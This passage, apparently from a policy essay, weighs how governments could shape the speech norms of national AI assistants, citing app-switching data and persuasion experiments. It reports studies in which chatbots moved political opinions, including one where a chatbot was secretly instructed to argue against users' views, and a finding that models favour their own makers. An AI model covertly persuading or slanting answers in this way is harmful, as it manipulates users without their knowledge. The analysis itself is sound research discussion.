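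*ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports Sensor Tower estimates that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295 percent in a day. On 2 March, Americans downloaded Claude more often than ChatGPT for the first time. Yet ChatGPT's daily app users in the United States were only 2 percent below the previous week, and its worldwide mobile audience was 60 times the size of Claude's.

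Many people seem to have added Claude and kept ChatGPT. Daniel McCarthy, a marketing researcher quoted in the University of Maryland Smith School of Business's *New Study Finds AI Assistant Market Isn't Zero-Sum* (2026), said that OpenAI's active users were "basically flat" immediately afterward, while Anthropic's rose sharply. In Epoch AI's surveys of American adults, weekly use of Claude rose from 3.0 percent in early March to 4.4 percent ten days later and was 4.3 percent in April, though the surveys don't show why.

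The boycott also doesn't fully explain Claude's rise or ChatGPT's decline. Claude had already climbed from 42nd place into the top ten of Apple's App Store after its Super Bowl adverts, according to Fortune (2026). News outlets were reporting ChatGPT's falling share of app users three weeks before the Pentagon deal.

People were protesting a company's conduct rather than a slant in its answers, so the episode is only an indirect guide to what a national assistant would face. It does suggest that an assistant loses few regular users to public outrage. If 2 percent of a national assistant's users left for good, its average share in the invented example would fall from about 20 to 19.6 percent. In the same example, its reach fell by three-quarters when users kept the assistant but took their sensitive questions elsewhere.

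### How much the answers change opinions

Reach measures how many answers a norm changes, but governments mostly care about what people think afterwards. Conversations designed to persuade can have large effects on opinion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. In conversations averaging about nine minutes, a model simply told to be persuasive moved people 8.3 points towards its side on a 100-point scale. A model that concentrated on facts and evidence moved them 10.6 points. In one experiment, between 36 and 42 percent of the effect remained a month later. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

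*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) later compared AI with selected human persuaders in 18,978 conversations and found AI more persuasive than even elite debaters. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizeable effects on behaviour as well as attitudes. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) gives a more modest estimate, finding a chatbot no more persuasive than a campaign advert of 30 to 60 seconds.

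In all these experiments, researchers arranged for the persuasion to happen, whereas a national assistant usually has to wait for its users to raise a subject. Velez and colleagues tested persuasion under that constraint. Participants first used a chatbot for ordinary tasks for four weeks without any persuasion. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever there was a natural opening in the conversation. Another group used an unmodified chatbot for eight weeks and then had one conversation that openly tried to change their minds.

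| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | About 1 point | About 21 points |

People rarely encountered the hidden persuasion. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen any mention of the subject, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page. Even then, 40 percent never saw it. Among those who did, the effect was about 0.07 standard deviations, only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose earlier conversations offered more openings got more than twice as many persuasive messages but didn't change their minds any more than the others did.

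These results give a rough idea of how much a slanted national assistant could shift public opinion. If 20 in every 100 adults discuss politics with it, and its slant moves support for a policy by 1 point among them, national support moves by 0.2 points. If 15 of those 20 take their political questions elsewhere, national support moves by 0.05 points. Even a 21-point effect among the remaining five would move national support by only about one point, and all five would have to complete a conversation meant to change their minds.

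The experiment lasted weeks and covered one issue, while an assistant could apply a broad outlook for years. Velez and colleagues also instructed the chatbot only through a system prompt, though training it to persuade might have worked better. None of these experiments tested what happens when somebody asks directly about a disputed island and gets more than a passing mention but less than a sustained argument.

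Speech norms can also work by keeping information from people. A Chinese teenager who has never heard of the Tiananmen Square protests has not been persuaded of anything, so measuring changes in opinion would miss the effect. Omission can achieve a lot when people have no other source, but if they can switch to another assistant, it works only on those who don't know there is something to ask about.

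### Norms people want and norms imposed on them

Some norms give people a reason to choose the national assistant. If it explains tenancy law accurately or works well in a dialect that ChatGPT handles badly, people will use it for those conversations, and the covariance is positive. The invented numbers below assume that each group of topics makes up 3 percent of conversations.

| Norm | National assistant's share (s) | Difference in answers (d) | Reach |
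|---|---|---|---|
| Better answers about local law and offices | 40% | 0.5 | 0.006 |
| Only the government's account of a contested matter | 5% | 0.5 | 0.00075 |
| The government's account in full, with the other side's | 20% | 0.2 | 0.0012 |

The norm people want reaches eight times as far as the imposed one. The last row shows that a milder norm can also reach further than a strict one if it keeps people from leaving the conversation. For example, a norm that had the assistant explain South Korea's case for Dokdo at length and also describe Japan's claim would control each answer less but might influence more answers in total.

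Some speech norms follow legal limits, such as Germany's ban on Holocaust denial. Most Germans don't want to read such material, so a national assistant that refuses to produce it loses very few users. The refusal doesn't stop the few who do want it, because they will look for it elsewhere. Refusing does keep a publicly funded service from spreading denial, but doing more than that requires a law that binds every supplier.

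A parent may pick the domestic assistant because it won't discuss suicide methods or sex with a 13-year-old, but the child can install another one. Protecting children therefore depends more on rules that apply to every supplier and on the parent's control of the phone than on who made the model.

### People who do not switch

Some people have little choice of assistant. A school may give all its pupils the same one, and they may be less sceptical of it than adults would be. In interviews for *Exploring Teenagers' Trust in AI Chatbots* (2025), Chinese middle-school pupils mostly trusted chatbots for learning, and many assumed that AI was objective. History and politics are also a larger part of schoolwork than of everyday chat. If these subjects made up 10 percent of pupils' conversations, half of those conversations took place on the school's assistant, and its answers differed by 0.5, the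 norm's reach among pupils would be 0.025, more than thirty times that in the first example.

Education ministries already decide what goes into history textbooks, but anyone can read a textbook, while an assistant gives each pupil different answers in private. A ministry could reduce this problem by publishing the assistant's hidden instructions and test questions, and by letting teachers and historians add questions of their own. Just Security recommends that governments assess how their AI systems affect human rights and let affected communities comment.

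Civil servants rarely need to discuss disputed islands at work, but their assistant's norms can reach people who have never used it. If a benefits office drafts its letters with AI, every applicant gets the assistant's tone and its account of their rights. Applicants can't choose which assistant the office uses, although a human official is still responsible for the letters.

People who use the assistant built into their phone or messenger are free to switch but may never think about it, like the inattentive users in the American search experiment. They are therefore easier to keep than people who chose an assistant deliberately. They aren't much easier to persuade, because they still have to raise a political subject before the assistant can influence their views.

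### What a government can still do

A government that cares about how assistants describe its country has four options. The estimates of reach are based on the sensitive topics in the first example, where complete coverage would give 0.015.

| Option | Reach in the example | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Persuade by quality | 0.0012, with the milder norm and a 20% share | Paying every year to stay competitive, and allowing frank answers |
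| Bind all suppliers by law | Up to 0.015, if all comply | Suppliers may leave, and users lose access to other answers |
| Block foreign assistants | 0.0075, if half of sensitive conversations move to VPNs | Users lose products they prefer |
| Accept plural answers | None from the state | The government gives up control over how assistants frame contested matters |

**Persuading by quality** means giving people an assistant good enough that they bring it their political questions too. Besides paying for it, the government has to tolerate criticism of itself, because people will take those questions elsewhere if the assistant avoids them. It also has to leave users' data alone, or people like the graduate student in Shanghai will confide in a foreign company instead.

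A law that binds every supplier works well for narrow limits that most citizens support. If a government used such a law to impose an official account of politics, people would repeatedly see notices about missing material, and some would switch to services that ignore the law or to open-weight models on their own computers.

Blocking is the most expensive option because it amounts to a country imposing a general cut-off on itself. In the earlier invented example of a country the size of South Korea, losing all American assistants cost $15 million a day, or about $5.5 billion a year, even with a domestic fallback. The government would also need to police VPNs, because the people who most want another answer are the most likely to use one. *Censorship Chokepoints* reports that China allows only a few approved and closely monitored VPN apps in its app stores. Blocking can also lead to restrictions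 on the wider internet. Just Security reports that Belarus ordered the blocking of all websites hosted abroad before its January 2025 election, and that a senior scientist working on Iran's national AI platform said it was designed to work even if the country were cut off from the global internet.

A government that accepts a range of answers from assistants can still publish its own case online and watch for sudden changes in what they say. Velez and colleagues point out that hidden persuasion has to show up in a chatbot's answers, so outsiders can detect it by asking the same questions repeatedly. A public body independent of ministers could put a few hundred questions to every major assistant each month, in the country's own languages, and publish the answers. Modern Diplomacy's *AI Chatbots as Digital Diplomats*, an opinion piece by a student in Islamabad, opposes bans and suggests that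 assistants could warn users about the limits of their local knowledge when discussing politics.

### Whose norms, if not the state's

The main objection to legal limits and blocking is that they let a government decide what its citizens may learn about it. A government that controls the courts and the police can also punish people for what they ask, which makes its control more dangerous than a company's. Even if a rule about national culture is well meant, a later government with worse intentions may inherit it.

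Supporters of national norms reply, with some justification, that foreign companies already impose their own norms without being answerable to the country's voters. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) found that models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI discussed controversies about their own makers more favourably than those about other companies. In *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), Anthropic promises comprehensive, accurate and balanced answers on politics, but it decides what counts as balanced in every country where Claude is available. Companies also answer to their own governments. When Anthropic described its efforts to make Claude politically even-handed in November 2025, the Trump administration was campaigning against "woke AI", as Fortune (2025) reported. Kenyans and Koreans had no say in that dispute, though it could affect the answers they get.

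This reply is a good argument for adding a national assistant to the market but a much weaker one for removing the foreign ones. A citizen who can compare ChatGPT's answers with a domestic assistant's is better protected from both the company and the state than someone who can use only one of the two. The reply could also justify requiring every supplier, including a state-backed one, to disclose what its assistant leaves out and why. That would limit the companies' power without giving the government control over the answers.
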